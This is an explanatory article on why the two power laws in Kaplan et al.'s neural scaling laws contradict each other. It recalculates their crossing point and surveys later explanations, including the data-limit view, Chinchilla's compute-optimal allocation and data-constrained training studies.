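# The Contradiction Point in Kaplan et al.'s Scaling Laws: Why the Power Laws Must Break Down

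## How two scaling laws came to contradict each other

A neural scaling law is an equation that relates a neural network's performance to the resources used to train it. The best-known early laws for language models come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, a team based mostly at the AI company OpenAI. They also noted that two of their laws cannot both hold indefinitely, because far enough beyond the experiments, one predicts better performance than the other allows. They estimated that the two laws cross at about 10^4 petaflop-days of computation and a model of about 10^12 parameters, and concluded that their laws must break down there or earlier.

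### Loss, tokens, parameters and compute

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words (about 4.3 characters each in Kaplan et al.'s data). At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, measured on text outside its training data. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A loss of 1.7 nats per token means that the model gave the correct token a probability of e^-1.7, or about 18 percent, as a geometric average. Lower loss is better, but even a perfect predictor would have a loss above zero, because the preceding text does not fully determine the next token. That remaining loss is the entropy of language.

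In Kaplan et al., N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, excluding the embeddings that turn tokens and their positions into vectors. D is the number of tokens in the training data. C is compute, the total arithmetic of the training run, measured in petaflop-days (PF-days); one PF-day is 8.64 × 10^19 floating-point operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, two to run the network forward and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters, so a run that uses each token once takes about 6ND operations.

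A power law for the loss has the form L = (X_c/X)^α, where X is one of these resources and X_c and α are fitted constants. On logarithmic axes it is a straight line with slope −α, so each tenfold increase in X multiplies the loss by the same factor, 10^-α. This regularity does not guarantee that the line will hold beyond the fitted range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats these laws as local empirical models, since the slope can differ from one experimental regime to another.

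### The fits

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers, the network design behind most modern language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. The text was WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the training sets ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Two of the resulting laws matter here:

L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

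The first is the compute-efficient curve, which gives the lowest loss reachable with C PF-days of compute, split optimally between a larger model and more data. To measure the second, the data-limited curve, the team trained a model of about 0.7 billion parameters on fixed subsets of WebText2, making repeated passes over each subset until the loss on unseen text stopped falling.

The C in the first law is an estimate of the minimum compute a run would have needed with small batches. A network updates its parameters after each batch of tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues adjusted for batch size because very large batches waste some compute. At the batch size they recommend as a compromise between speed and compute efficiency, a run uses twice that minimum.

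They also fitted how the optimal division changes as the budget grows:

N = 1.3 × 10^9 × C^0.73

D = 2 × 10^10 × C^0.27

With ten times the compute, the efficient plan is to train a model about 5.4 times larger on only about 1.9 times as much data, and this imbalance leads to the contradiction.

### Why the lines must meet

The argument needs four premises:

- The compute-efficient curve continues, so that L(C) keeps falling as C^-0.050.
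- The data-limited curve continues too, and no run on D distinct tokens can end below L(D).
- Along the efficient plan, the number of tokens processed keeps growing only as about C^0.27.
- A run cannot learn from more distinct tokens than it processes.

The last premise is true by definition. A run that processes 100 billion tokens can train on at most 100 billion different ones, and on fewer if it repeats any. The token count of the efficient plan is therefore an upper limit on its data, so L(D) at that count is a lower bound on its loss. Substituting the formula for D into L(D) gives a bound that falls as C^(−0.095 × 0.27), or about C^-0.026. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the compute-efficient curve by about 11 percent and the bound by about 6 percent. The curve starts above the bound and falls faster, so the two must meet. The figures below follow from the four fits.

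| Compute (PF-days) | Model size N | Tokens D | Loss from L(C) | Floor from L(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 × 10^9 | 2.0 × 10^10 | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 10^2 | 3.7 × 10^10 | 6.9 × 10^10 | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10^4 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 2.4 × 10^11 | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 10^6 | 3.1 × 10^13 | 8.3 × 10^11 | 1.33 | 1.49 |

In the last row, the predicted loss under the efficient plan is 1.33 nats, but under the other law no model trained on the same data can get below 1.49. The blogger nostalgebraist explained in *the scaling inconsistency* that this is absurd, because a model would learn more from one pass over its data than any model could learn from the same data in any number of passes.

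This conflict comes only from the shortage of data, not from model size. The paper's law for models with ample data, L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076, falls as about C^-0.055 when model size follows the compute-efficient plan. That is slightly faster than L(C) falls, so L(C) never drops below L(N).

Kaplan and colleagues also describe the shortage as a problem of overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its training text that do not carry over to new text. From runs that varied model size and data together, they estimated that a model needs about 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens to keep overfitting negligible. Along the efficient plan, this requirement grows as C^0.54, while the supply grows only as C^0.27. They note that training would then overfit "even if the training process never re-uses any data". This prediction is odd because overfitting normally comes from repetition. On a first pass,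 every token is new to the model, so the loss on it is a fair estimate of the loss on unseen text, and the usual gap between the two cannot develop. Any problem in a single pass would have to take a different form, probably progress slowing to the rate at which new text comes in.

The overfitting rule is also stricter than necessary for the argument. At 1 PF-day, it already requires about 2.8 × 10^10 tokens while the efficient plan supplies only 2 × 10^10, though nothing impossible happens at that scale. The rule is meant for models trained to within about 0.02 of their final loss, whereas an efficient run deliberately stops about 10 percent above its final loss. Falling short of the rule therefore doesn't establish a contradiction without the comparison with L(D).

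The floor given by L(D) is an empirical fit for one way of training. Kaplan and colleagues used 10 percent dropout throughout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to limit overfitting, and they warn that better regularization or data augmentation could change the results. The fit is also less certain for the largest datasets. For the 22 billion training tokens of WebText2, L(D) gives a loss of about 2.1 nats, but the model-size law gives a best loss of about 2.4 for the 0.7-billion-parameter model used in the fit. That model was too small to show the data limit at that scale, so the curve is an extrapolation even at dataset sizes within WebText2.

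The premise about the efficient plan's data, on the other hand, turns out to be dispensable. A forum post by Lanrian, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, reaches the contradiction without it. The post uses the paper's combined law for a model of size N trained to convergence on D tokens:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

Training to convergence means reading each token at least once, which takes at least 6ND operations. For any given loss, some pair of N and D reaches it with the least compute. At a low enough loss, even this pair needs more compute than L(C) predicts, and according to the post, the two curves first coincide at around a trillion parameters. This happens because, under the best division of compute, the loss falls as C to the power −1/(1/0.076 + 1/0.095), or about C^-0.042. That is still slower than the C^-0.050 of L(C), though much closer to it than the C^-0.026 of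 the original argument. With the constants of the separate fits above, the curves meet at about 5 × 10^4 PF-days and 6 × 10^11 parameters. Dividing the compute differently therefore postpones the contradiction but does not prevent it as long as L(C) and L(N, D) both hold.

### Solving for the crossing

Kaplan and colleagues print the coordinates of the crossing without the intermediate steps. The working below is a recalculation from their fits, not their own. At the crossing the two losses are equal:

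(3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 = (5.4 × 10^13 / (2 × 10^10 × C^0.27))^0.095

Gathering the constants on each side gives

2.658 × C^-0.0500 = 2.118 × C^-0.0257

and dividing one side by the other leaves

C^0.0243 = 1.255

Taking logarithms with unrounded exponents gives ln C = 0.2270 / 0.02435 = 9.32, so C* is about 1.1 × 10^4 PF-days. The allocation fits then give N* ≈ 1.2 × 10^12 parameters and D* ≈ 2.5 × 10^11 tokens, and both loss laws give L* ≈ 1.67 nats per token. The compute, parameter count and loss agree well with the printed values, but the token count is about a quarter of the printed 10^12.

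Part of the discrepancy comes from a second formula for the data. In the main text, Kaplan and colleagues write the growth of D as 4 × 10^10 × C^0.26, where their appendix has 2 × 10^10 × C^0.27. They obtain it by dividing the compute of a single-pass run, 2C, by 6N. But their own fit for N, put into that expression, gives 2.2 × 10^10, which matches the appendix and is about half the figure in the text. A factor of two sounds harmless. Here it moves the crossing by a factor of ten:

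| Fits used | C* (PF-days) | N* | D* | L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed by Kaplan et al. | 10^4 | 10^12 | 10^12 | 1.7 |
| Appendix formula for data | 1.1 × 10^4 | 1.2 × 10^12 | 2.5 × 10^11 | 1.67 |
| Main-text formula for data | 1.1 × 10^5 | 6 × 10^12 | 8 × 10^11 | 1.49 |
| Appendix formula, alternative L(D) fit | 2.6 × 10^5 | 1.2 × 10^13 | 6 × 10^11 | 1.42 |

The last row uses a different pair of constants from the same paper. When Kaplan and colleagues fitted the combined law for N and D, they got a data exponent of 0.103 and a constant of 1.8 × 10^13. They describe the differences from the separate fits as very slight, which is fair over the range of their experiments, but these differences change the compute at the crossing by a factor of more than twenty.

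The printed values also do not quite agree with one another. L(D) gives a loss of 1.46 nats at 10^12 tokens and 1.7 nats at about 2 × 10^11 tokens. It seems safest to read the printed D* as an order of magnitude.

The crossing point is this sensitive because the two lines are nearly parallel, and the difference between their slopes, 0.024, is in the denominator of the solution. Doubling the constant in the data formula without changing its exponent multiplies C* by about 15. Henighan, Kaplan, Katz and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, found the same problem when they repeated the analysis on models of small images. They shaded the region that results from changing the model-size exponent by 5 percent either way, and called the projections extremely sensitive. Changing the model-size exponent for language, 0.73, by the same 5 percent, with the data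 formula fixed at 1 PF-day, puts the crossing anywhere from about 3,500 to 53,000 PF-days.

Kaplan and colleagues warn that their numbers could be off by an order of magnitude in either direction. That range looks a little narrow on the high side, given the results from their own alternative constants. L* changes far less, from 1.67 down to 1.42 in the recalculated rows, because the loss changes slowly with compute. But the uncertainty in C* is what matters for working out which training run should have reached the contradiction point.

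### Two deductions and a conjecture

The paper makes several separate claims about the end of its trends. One is that pure power laws must eventually fail, because they predict that loss approaches zero as the resource grows, and the entropy of language is not zero. This would be true even if the two laws' predictions never crossed, and it doesn't establish where the trends end. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of leveling off in their data. Later laws usually include the limit as an explicit constant. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes the now-common form as a minimum loss plus one term for too small a model and another for too little data.

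The separate claim that these particular laws fail at or before the crossing follows from the premises by arithmetic. Henighan and colleagues conclude that L(D), L(C) or the trend for the optimal model size must fail. In their image experiments, the extrapolated lines still crossed after they subtracted the fitted floor from each curve, so the entropy of the data does not explain the contradiction. The deduction does not identify which law fails, and the failure could come well before 10^4 PF-days.

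Kaplan and colleagues conjecture that the crossing has a deeper meaning, and only this part of their argument is conjecture. They suggest that L* roughly estimates the entropy of language, so a model at the crossing would have extracted all the reliable information in text. Henighan and colleagues proposed a less dramatic reading, in which data replace model size as the limit and the compute-efficient curve bends to follow L(D). A third reading is that the crossing came from a mistaken estimate of how to divide compute. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traced that estimate's exponent of 0.73 to small models and the omission of embedding parameters.

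## The view that data takes over from model size

*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, published in October 2020 by largely the same authors as the original laws, suggests that both laws hold, each in its own range. In this view, loss follows the compute-efficient curve until the two curves cross, and L(D) after that. Beyond the crossing, further compute helps only if it is used to train on more text.

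### Learning curves and the data limit

The argument for this view starts with learning curves, which track a model's loss during training. In a single pass through the data, every token is new to the model, so its learning curve can be plotted on the same axes as L(D) and should never fall below it. The gap between the two curves is the improvement that the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, failed to extract from the tokens in that single pass. Henighan and colleagues found that the gap narrows as models grow.

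That would explain why L(C) is so steep. As long as there is a gap, a larger model can lower the loss without much more text, because it makes better use of the text it gets. But once a single pass extracts nearly everything from the text, repeating it doesn't help, and only new tokens can lower the loss. L(C) would therefore stay steep only while optimization remained inefficient.

Henighan and colleagues studied the problem on about 10^8 web images, shrunk to 8×8 or 16×16 pixels. Each pixel supplies three tokens, one per color channel, so an image is a sequence of 192 or 768 tokens. For the 16×16 images, the best model size grew as N ≈ 2.8 × 10^8 × C^0.74, almost the same exponent as for text. Combined with the 6ND rule, this means an efficient run on D tokens uses compute C ≈ 5 × 10^-42 × D^3.9. Such a run on ten times the data takes nearly 8,000 times the compute, so L(D) falls very slowly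 as compute grows. If the exponent 0.74 were 5 percent higher or lower, the exponent 3.9 would be about 4.5 or 3.4.

For images, the crossing persisted even after Henighan and colleagues subtracted a fitted floor from the losses. The data and compute trends also give nearly the same floor, at 2,013 and 2,023 nats per image for 16×16 images, and 599 and 602 for 8×8. A mismatch between the floors therefore can't be the cause either, at least while the loss above the floor is large compared with the 10- and 3-nat differences.

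For text, they compared L(D) with the learning curves of the GPT-3 family, OpenAI's 2020 language models of up to 175 billion parameters. The comparison is loose, because L(D) was fitted on slightly different text, using models with half the context length. In the published fits, the compute trend for the GPT-3 family predicts a loss of 1.73 nats for a run of GPT-3's size, with 300 billion tokens and about 3,600 PF-days, while L(D) predicts 1.64 nats for 300 billion tokens. By this rough estimate, better optimization could have lowered the loss by only about another 5 percent.

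Henighan and colleagues call their explanation a plausible hypothesis but write that they "do not know for certain" how the inconsistency resolves. They expect that, if the hypothesis is right, the best balance between model size and data will change, perhaps following the overfitting trends. Under the original paper's rule, data would grow as N^0.74, so compute would grow as N^1.74. Model size would then grow as C^0.57 instead of C^0.73, and data as C^0.43 instead of C^0.27. This is much closer to the roughly equal split that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind measured in 2022.

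### Nostalgebraist's explanation and forecast

After the image experiments appeared, nostalgebraist compared training to quarrying, with a larger model as a better extractor and the number of distinct tokens as the size of the quarry. The argument depends on the rule that an efficient run stops about 10 percent above the loss it would reach at convergence. That figure comes from Kaplan and colleagues' fit for learning curves, which adds a model-size term falling as N^-0.077 to a training-time term falling as S^-0.76, where N is the model size and S is the number of parameter updates. For a fixed product of N and S, the sum is lowest when the training-time term is 0.077/0.76, or about 10 percent, of the model-size term. Any compute left at that point lowers the loss more if it is used to train a larger model.

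Nostalgebraist pointed out that the advice to prefer a larger model assumes that models learn inefficiently from their data. If a model learns nearly everything it can in one pass, it is already within 10 percent of its converged loss when it reaches the end of the data, and there is no longer a reason to prefer a larger one.

The argument is imprecise because it uses "converged" in two senses. The learning-curve fit has no term for data, so "converged" in the 10 percent rule means converged with unlimited text, while nostalgebraist means converged on the text available. The argument can be repaired by keeping to the rule's sense, which sets the target 10 percent above the loss that a model of that size would reach with unlimited text. This target falls as models grow, and eventually it lies below L(D) for the tokens that the run reads. From then on, the run can't reach its target without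 more text.

GPT-3's learning curve ran so close to L(D) that nostalgebraist thought data had already taken over from model size. There also seemed to be little text left to train on. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, about 238 billion of them distinct, and nostalgebraist put all of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, at 410 billion. Nostalgebraist concluded that training on text alone would "not continue productively much past GPT-3", and that a smarter GPT-4 would have to learn from other media as well.

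In the comments, the writer Gwern agreed that slower, data-only scaling lay ahead, but blamed training on random samples of text. Gwern proposed a simple form of active learning that uses a small model to filter Common Crawl first, discarding text it predicts too easily. The model being trained would then learn more from each remaining token, and L(D) would fall faster. Other commenters objected that the hardest text to predict is often noise, and that discarding text makes little sense when data is scarce. One suggested choosing passages on which a smaller model had improved fastest when it was at the same level of loss.

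Nostalgebraist doubted that large single-domain collections, such as the code on GitHub, could replace the breadth of a web crawl. Gwern replied that GitHub has plenty of breadth, because its text spans thousands of natural and artificial languages and includes bug reports, arguments and even banned books. Gwern also argued that a model would need common sense and world knowledge to predict this text.

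The forecast correctly predicted the shift toward data, but far more text was available than nostalgebraist assumed. Hoffmann and colleagues' text-only model outperformed GPT-3 at less than half its size, after being trained on more than four times as many tokens. The figure of 410 billion tokens covered only OpenAI's filtered selection from Common Crawl, not the whole archive. FineWeb, a cleaned and deduplicated dataset from the same archive, holds 18.5 trillion tokens according to *Repetition Mismatch* (2026), or 45 times as many.

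Even so, the shortage may only be delayed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3 percent. Leading developers now filter their text aggressively and repeat the best parts, which resembles Gwern's suggestion.

### What a second pass is worth

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models for several epochs on a fixed set of tokens, then worked out how much fresh text the same model would have needed to reach the same loss in one pass. For models of 23 to 361 million parameters, a token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. Repeating a token would be almost worthless if large models learned nearly everything from it the first time.

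In a separate series on a fixed billion tokens, the value of a second epoch stayed between 0.93 and 1.01 as models grew from 59 million to 1 billion parameters. This counts against Henighan and colleagues' mechanism at these sizes, because the models still had a lot to learn from the text after one pass, and larger models didn't visibly have less. With four epochs, the average value of a repeated token did fall with model size, from 0.81 to 0.59. The larger models may have learned what they could from the text sooner, or they may have overfitted, and this measure doesn't distinguish the two. The series also stops at one token per parameter, while Kaplan and colleagues' efficient plan supplies only about 0.2 at the crossing, so a trillion-parameter model could behave differently.

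For any one training recipe, however, a fixed amount of data does limit how low the loss can go. Chai and Xiong predict from their fits that the lowest loss on 500 million distinct tokens comes from a 164-million-parameter model trained for 5.3 epochs, and on a billion tokens from a 297-million-parameter model trained for 5.6. Within the range they tested, using more compute than this raises the loss, whether it is used for a larger model or more epochs.

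### How far better training lowers the limit

Kaplan and colleagues' L(D) is likewise the lowest loss that one training recipe can reach on a given amount of text, and they had not tuned the recipe's dropout to the dataset size. Later experiments show how much lower the loss can go with the same amount of text.

One of the simplest changes is stronger weight decay, which pulls the parameters toward zero at each update to limit overfitting. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* adds a penalty for repetition to the usual scaling law. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to the number of extra epochs times the number of parameters per distinct token. Raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut this penalty by about 70 percent. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a 257-million-parameter model trained on 100 million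 tokens reached a loss of 3.88 nats with the usual weight decay and 3.42 with much stronger weight decay and retuned training. Adding a second training task, predicting the next token from text with random gaps, then helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much data.

Kim and colleagues tried to find how low the loss can go when data is fixed and compute is unlimited. They used a dataset of 200 million tokens of web text. With standard weight decay and the best choice of model size and epochs, the lowest loss was 3.75 nats, and a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. With weight decay up to about 30 times stronger, the loss kept falling as models grew, toward a fitted limit of 3.43. Ensembles, which average the outputs of several independently trained models, lowered it further. Extrapolating to infinitely many models of infinite size gives a loss of 3.17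 nats, and the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match it. Much of this gain does not depend on extrapolation, since the standard recipe would need 3.75 times as much data to match an ensemble they trained of five 1.4-billion-parameter models.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, trained on 100 million tokens and combined hundreds of snapshots saved from a few long runs. After a warm-up, each snapshot also learned from the previous one's predictions, and a final step learned how much weight to give each snapshot. With 960 epochs in total, the combined model reached a loss of 2.99 nats, which they report as a 12.9-fold gain in data efficiency. That gain isn't comparable with Kim and colleagues' 5.17, because it was measured against a different reference model.

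Synthetic text gives weaker evidence about how much a model can learn from D tokens alone. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had Llama 3.1 8B rephrase each document up to 32 times, which helped as much as having 1.48 times the original data. Inserting generated explanations between the parts of a document raised this to 1.80 times. They argue from further tests that the gain does not come only from Llama's existing knowledge, but Llama was trained on far more than the 200 million tokens in the experiment.

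These gains could move the crossing a long way. If better training makes each token worth k times as much, L(D) falls by a factor of k^0.095 and C* rises by a factor of about k^3.9. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, strong weight decay and larger models were worth 2.29 times the data, which would move the crossing from about 10^4 to about 3 × 10^5 PF-days. The full factor of 5.17 would move it to about 7 × 10^6. These estimates are rough because the factors come from datasets about a thousand times smaller than D* and the calculation leaves L(C) unchanged. Still, a model could score below Kaplan and colleagues' L(D) simply because it had a better training recipe.

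### Why the slope may be harder to change

Lowering L(D) by a constant factor only postpones the crossing. To prevent it while data grows as C^0.27, L(D) would need an exponent of at least 0.050/0.27, or about 0.19, twice the measured 0.095. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found little sign of such a change. The standard recipe, strong weight decay and ensembles all gave exponents of 0.23 to 0.24, with floors between 1.89 and 1.96 nats. These exponents describe only the loss above the floor, so they can't be compared directly with 0.19. For the whole loss, the standard recipe's slope is about 0.115 at 200 million tokens, and it flattens as data grows. Better training seems to multiply the value of data without changing how fast the loss falls, although each of these laws is based on only four dataset sizes.

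*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós et al., February 2026) suggests why. In its theory, the amount of training data limits how far back in a text a model can usefully look. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(-β). In a sample of D tokens, chance produces apparent correlations of about D^(-1/2), and a model can't learn from a real correlation weaker than this noise. The usable distance therefore grows as D^(1/(2β)). Longer context makes the next token easier to predict, and the remaining uncertainty falls toward the entropy of the text as n^(-γ). Substituting the usable distance for n shows that the loss above the entropy falls as D^(-γ/(2β)).

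Both β and γ are properties of the text, so the formula predicts the exponent without being fitted to learning curves. For TinyStories, a collection of machine-written short stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. The losses of Transformers trained on each dataset fell at about the predicted rates. Like Kim and colleagues' exponents, these apply to the loss above a floor, so the 0.185 does not mean that the crossing disappears.

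The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use all the context within its reach, and is therefore limited by that reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks but to hold for a broad class of deep ones. Those deep networks would share an exponent on a given dataset, but their constant factors could differ substantially. This fits the pattern in Kim and colleagues' results. It is also compatible with Gwern's proposal, because a different selection of text could have different values of β and γ.

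They also leave open whether other kinds of learners could have a larger exponent. In simple artificial languages, convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position, can learn from less data than the theory allows. Their own tests on real text reached usable distances of only a few to a few tens of tokens, so it is unknown whether the formula holds for training sets of trillions of tokens.

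## The view that compute was divided wrongly

Henighan and colleagues' hypothesis keeps the model-size exponent at 0.73 up to the crossing and changes it afterward. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (March 2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, found that 0.73 was too high well before the crossing. They estimated that model size and data should both grow roughly as the square root of compute. If data grows that quickly, L(D) falls almost as fast as L(C), and the two curves hardly approach each other.

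### Chinchilla and Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best division of compute in three ways:

- For each amount of compute, they found which learning curve had the lowest loss. This gave a model-size exponent of 0.50.
- They fixed nine compute budgets between 0.07 and 35 PF-days, trained models of different sizes on each, and fitted a parabola to the final losses to find the best size. This gave 0.49.
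- They fitted one equation for loss to all the runs, which gave 0.46.

Each data exponent is 1 minus the matching model-size exponent, which gives 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54. Repeating the second method on other text gave data exponents of 0.50 for a web dataset and 0.47 for computer code.

DeepMind then tested the result at scale. Its earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute, roughly 6,700 PF-days, but had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a collection of text datasets, and scored 67.6 percent against Gopher's 60.0 on MMLU, a test of exam-style questions. Some of the gain may have other causes, since Chinchilla used a better optimizer and its larger training set may have contained more of the test text.

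Gopher is also an imperfect test of Kaplan and colleagues' plan. With Gopher's compute, their formula recommends about 485 billion parameters and only 200 billion tokens, so Gopher was already closer to Chinchilla than their plan was. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two plans directly in a smaller experiment. For 10^21 operations, or about 12 PF-days, the older formula recommends 4.68 billion parameters and their own first method recommends 2.86 billion. They trained a model close to each size with the same batch size and learning rate, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss.

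### How much depends on the exponent

The effect on the crossing can be estimated by keeping L(C) and L(D) as Kaplan and colleagues fitted them and changing only the growth of data. If D = 2 × 10^10 × C^b, the bound from L(D) falls as C^(−0.095b). The curves meet at larger compute only if L(C) falls faster than this, which requires

b < 0.050/0.095 = 0.526

The original exponent of 0.27 is about half this threshold. With b = 0.5, the equation for the crossing becomes

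C^(0.0500 − 0.0475) = 1.255

so ln C is about 91, and C* moves from about 10^4 to about 10^39 PF-days. L(C) would by then have fallen to 0.03 nats per token, which would mean predicting text almost perfectly. The power laws would have failed long before that. Small changes in b still matter a great deal: the exponent for code, 0.47, puts the crossing at about 10^18 PF-days, and 0.54 removes it altogether.

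The figure of 10^39 comes from a sensitivity test and is not a corrected forecast, because a new division of compute would also change L(C). The allocation can't be the only mistake, since the curves in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* crossed even under the best division. If the joint law for N and D used there is roughly right, L(C) must be too steep, and a full explanation has to account for the slope of the loss as well as the growth of data.

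### Where the exponent of 0.73 came from

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule led Kaplan and colleagues to divide compute wrongly. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, and it usually decays during training. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for every run, so a model measured partway through was measured before its learning rate had fully decayed. Its loss was higher than that of a model whose schedule was set for that length of training, which made short runs look less effective than they were. Two later studies found other causes.

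Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute the error to Kaplan et al. leaving embedding parameters out of the count while studying small models. When a Transformer grows without changing shape, its embedding parameters grow in proportion to its width, while the rest grow as the cube of the width. Embeddings therefore make up most of a very small model and almost none of a very large one. In a model shaped like Chinchilla's with about 10 million non-embedding parameters, embeddings account for half the total.

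A simple case shows how this distorts the exponent. Suppose tokens should grow in proportion to total parameters. Among models that are nearly all embeddings, making the rest of the network 1,000 times larger makes the whole model only 10 times larger, so it needs only 10 times as many tokens. Compute measured without embeddings grows by a factor of 1,000 × 10, or 10^4. Model size, also measured without embeddings, therefore seems to grow as compute to the power 3/4, although the true exponent is 1/2.

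The original experiments ranged from this regime to one where embeddings hardly matter. To estimate the overall effect, Pearce and Song used the loss equation fitted to the Chinchilla runs to simulate learning curves for 20 models, ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, excluding embeddings. The fitted exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters. Fitting these runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with embedding parameters counted and 0.74 without them.

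The result of 0.49 is also relevant to the view that data becomes the limiting factor at the crossing. An equal split was already best for these models, which are far too small to be near the crossing. The experiment was tiny, with a context of only 16 tokens, but it suggests that an equal split can be best even before data runs short.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, worked at about the scale of the original study. They analyzed more than 900 runs of models with 5 to 901 million parameters, starting from settings close to the original ones and correcting them step by step. On RefinedWeb, a dataset of web pages, the results were:

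| Settings | Model-size exponent | Best model size at Chinchilla's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 0.835 | 3 trillion |
| Output layer's compute counted | 0.706 | 787 billion |
| Warmup shortened | 0.602 | 292 billion |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 183 billion |
| Optimizer tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.497 | 77 billion |

The output layer turns the network's final vectors into a probability for each possible token. Leaving it out of the compute count understates the compute of their largest model by about 10 percent and of their smallest by about 90 percent.

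Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises gradually. In the original study it lasted 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model. For some small models, that was longer than an entire efficient training run. These models needed extra text just to finish the warmup, so the best amount of data was too high for small models and seemed to grow slowly from there.

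The last correction was to tune the learning rate, the batch size and one of the optimizer's averaging settings separately for each model size. With the original batch size of about 524,000 tokens, efficient small models got only a few hundred updates. On OpenWebText2, which resembles the original study's data, the final exponent was 0.518.

The sequence starts at 0.835 because it reproduces the uncorrected exponent of Kaplan and colleagues, 0.88. Kaplan and colleagues then adjusted for batch size and got 0.73. To reproduce that figure, Porian and colleagues kept their tuned optimizer but restored the long warmup and left out the output layer again, which gave 0.717. The exponent used in the crossing argument therefore seems to be wrong mainly because of these two errors.

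The two studies agree that learning-rate decay was not the main cause. In Pearce and Song's experiments, training separate runs with their own decay schedules slightly raised the exponent, from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas this explanation would require it to fall. Parameter counting accounts for nearly all of the gap in their analysis, but Porian and colleagues also need the warmup to explain it. Porian and colleagues' account of how much each factor contributed seems more reliable, because they varied the warmup directly and used about 1,000 times as much compute. However, they tuned the optimizer for runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which could favor Chinchilla's ratio, though they estimate that the effect is small.

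All these errors shrink as models grow. The output layer becomes a negligible part of the network, and a fixed warmup becomes a small part of the training run. The exponent of 0.73 therefore describes a range of small models, and there was never a good reason to extrapolate it to a trillion parameters.

The steep slope of L(C) has a similar explanation. Pearce and Song fitted a pure power law to the losses in their simulation and got an exponent of 0.066 or 0.069, fairly close to the 0.057 Kaplan and colleagues found before adjusting for batch size. But the equation behind the simulation has a floor on the loss, so its slope flattens as compute grows. A pure power law fits the small models well but predicts too much improvement for the large ones.

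### A single equation for the loss

The third method of Hoffmann and colleagues uses the equation

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which they interpret as the entropy of text. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training. They obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

These constants turned out to be unreliable. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla scaling*, a study from the research organization Epoch AI, recovered much of the data from the published plots and found that the equation fitted it poorly. The reported confidence intervals were also so narrow that they would have required hundreds of thousands of runs instead of about 400. Their own fit is

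L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The refit raises the model-size exponent from 0.46 to 0.51. The third method then agrees with the other two, and with the 20 tokens per parameter used to train Chinchilla.

The contradiction cannot arise with either set of constants. An infinitely large model trained on D tokens would have a loss of E + B/D^β. A finite model's loss is higher by A/N^α, which is always positive, so no way of dividing compute can take the loss below this limit.

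In this equation, the loss is lowest for a given compute when αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so along the efficient plan the model-size term is always β/α times the data term (about 1.05 times in the refit). Measured above E, the compute-efficient loss and its data limit therefore fall at the same proportional rate, whereas the original lines had slopes of 0.050 and 0.026.

Under the refit, the best model at 10^4 PF-days has about 89 billion parameters and is trained on 1.6 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.96 nats, while an infinitely large model trained on the same tokens would reach 1.89. Increasing compute tenfold from there would lower the loss by about 3 percent, compared with 11 percent under L(C). The losses themselves aren't comparable with those of Kaplan and colleagues, because the text and tokens differ.

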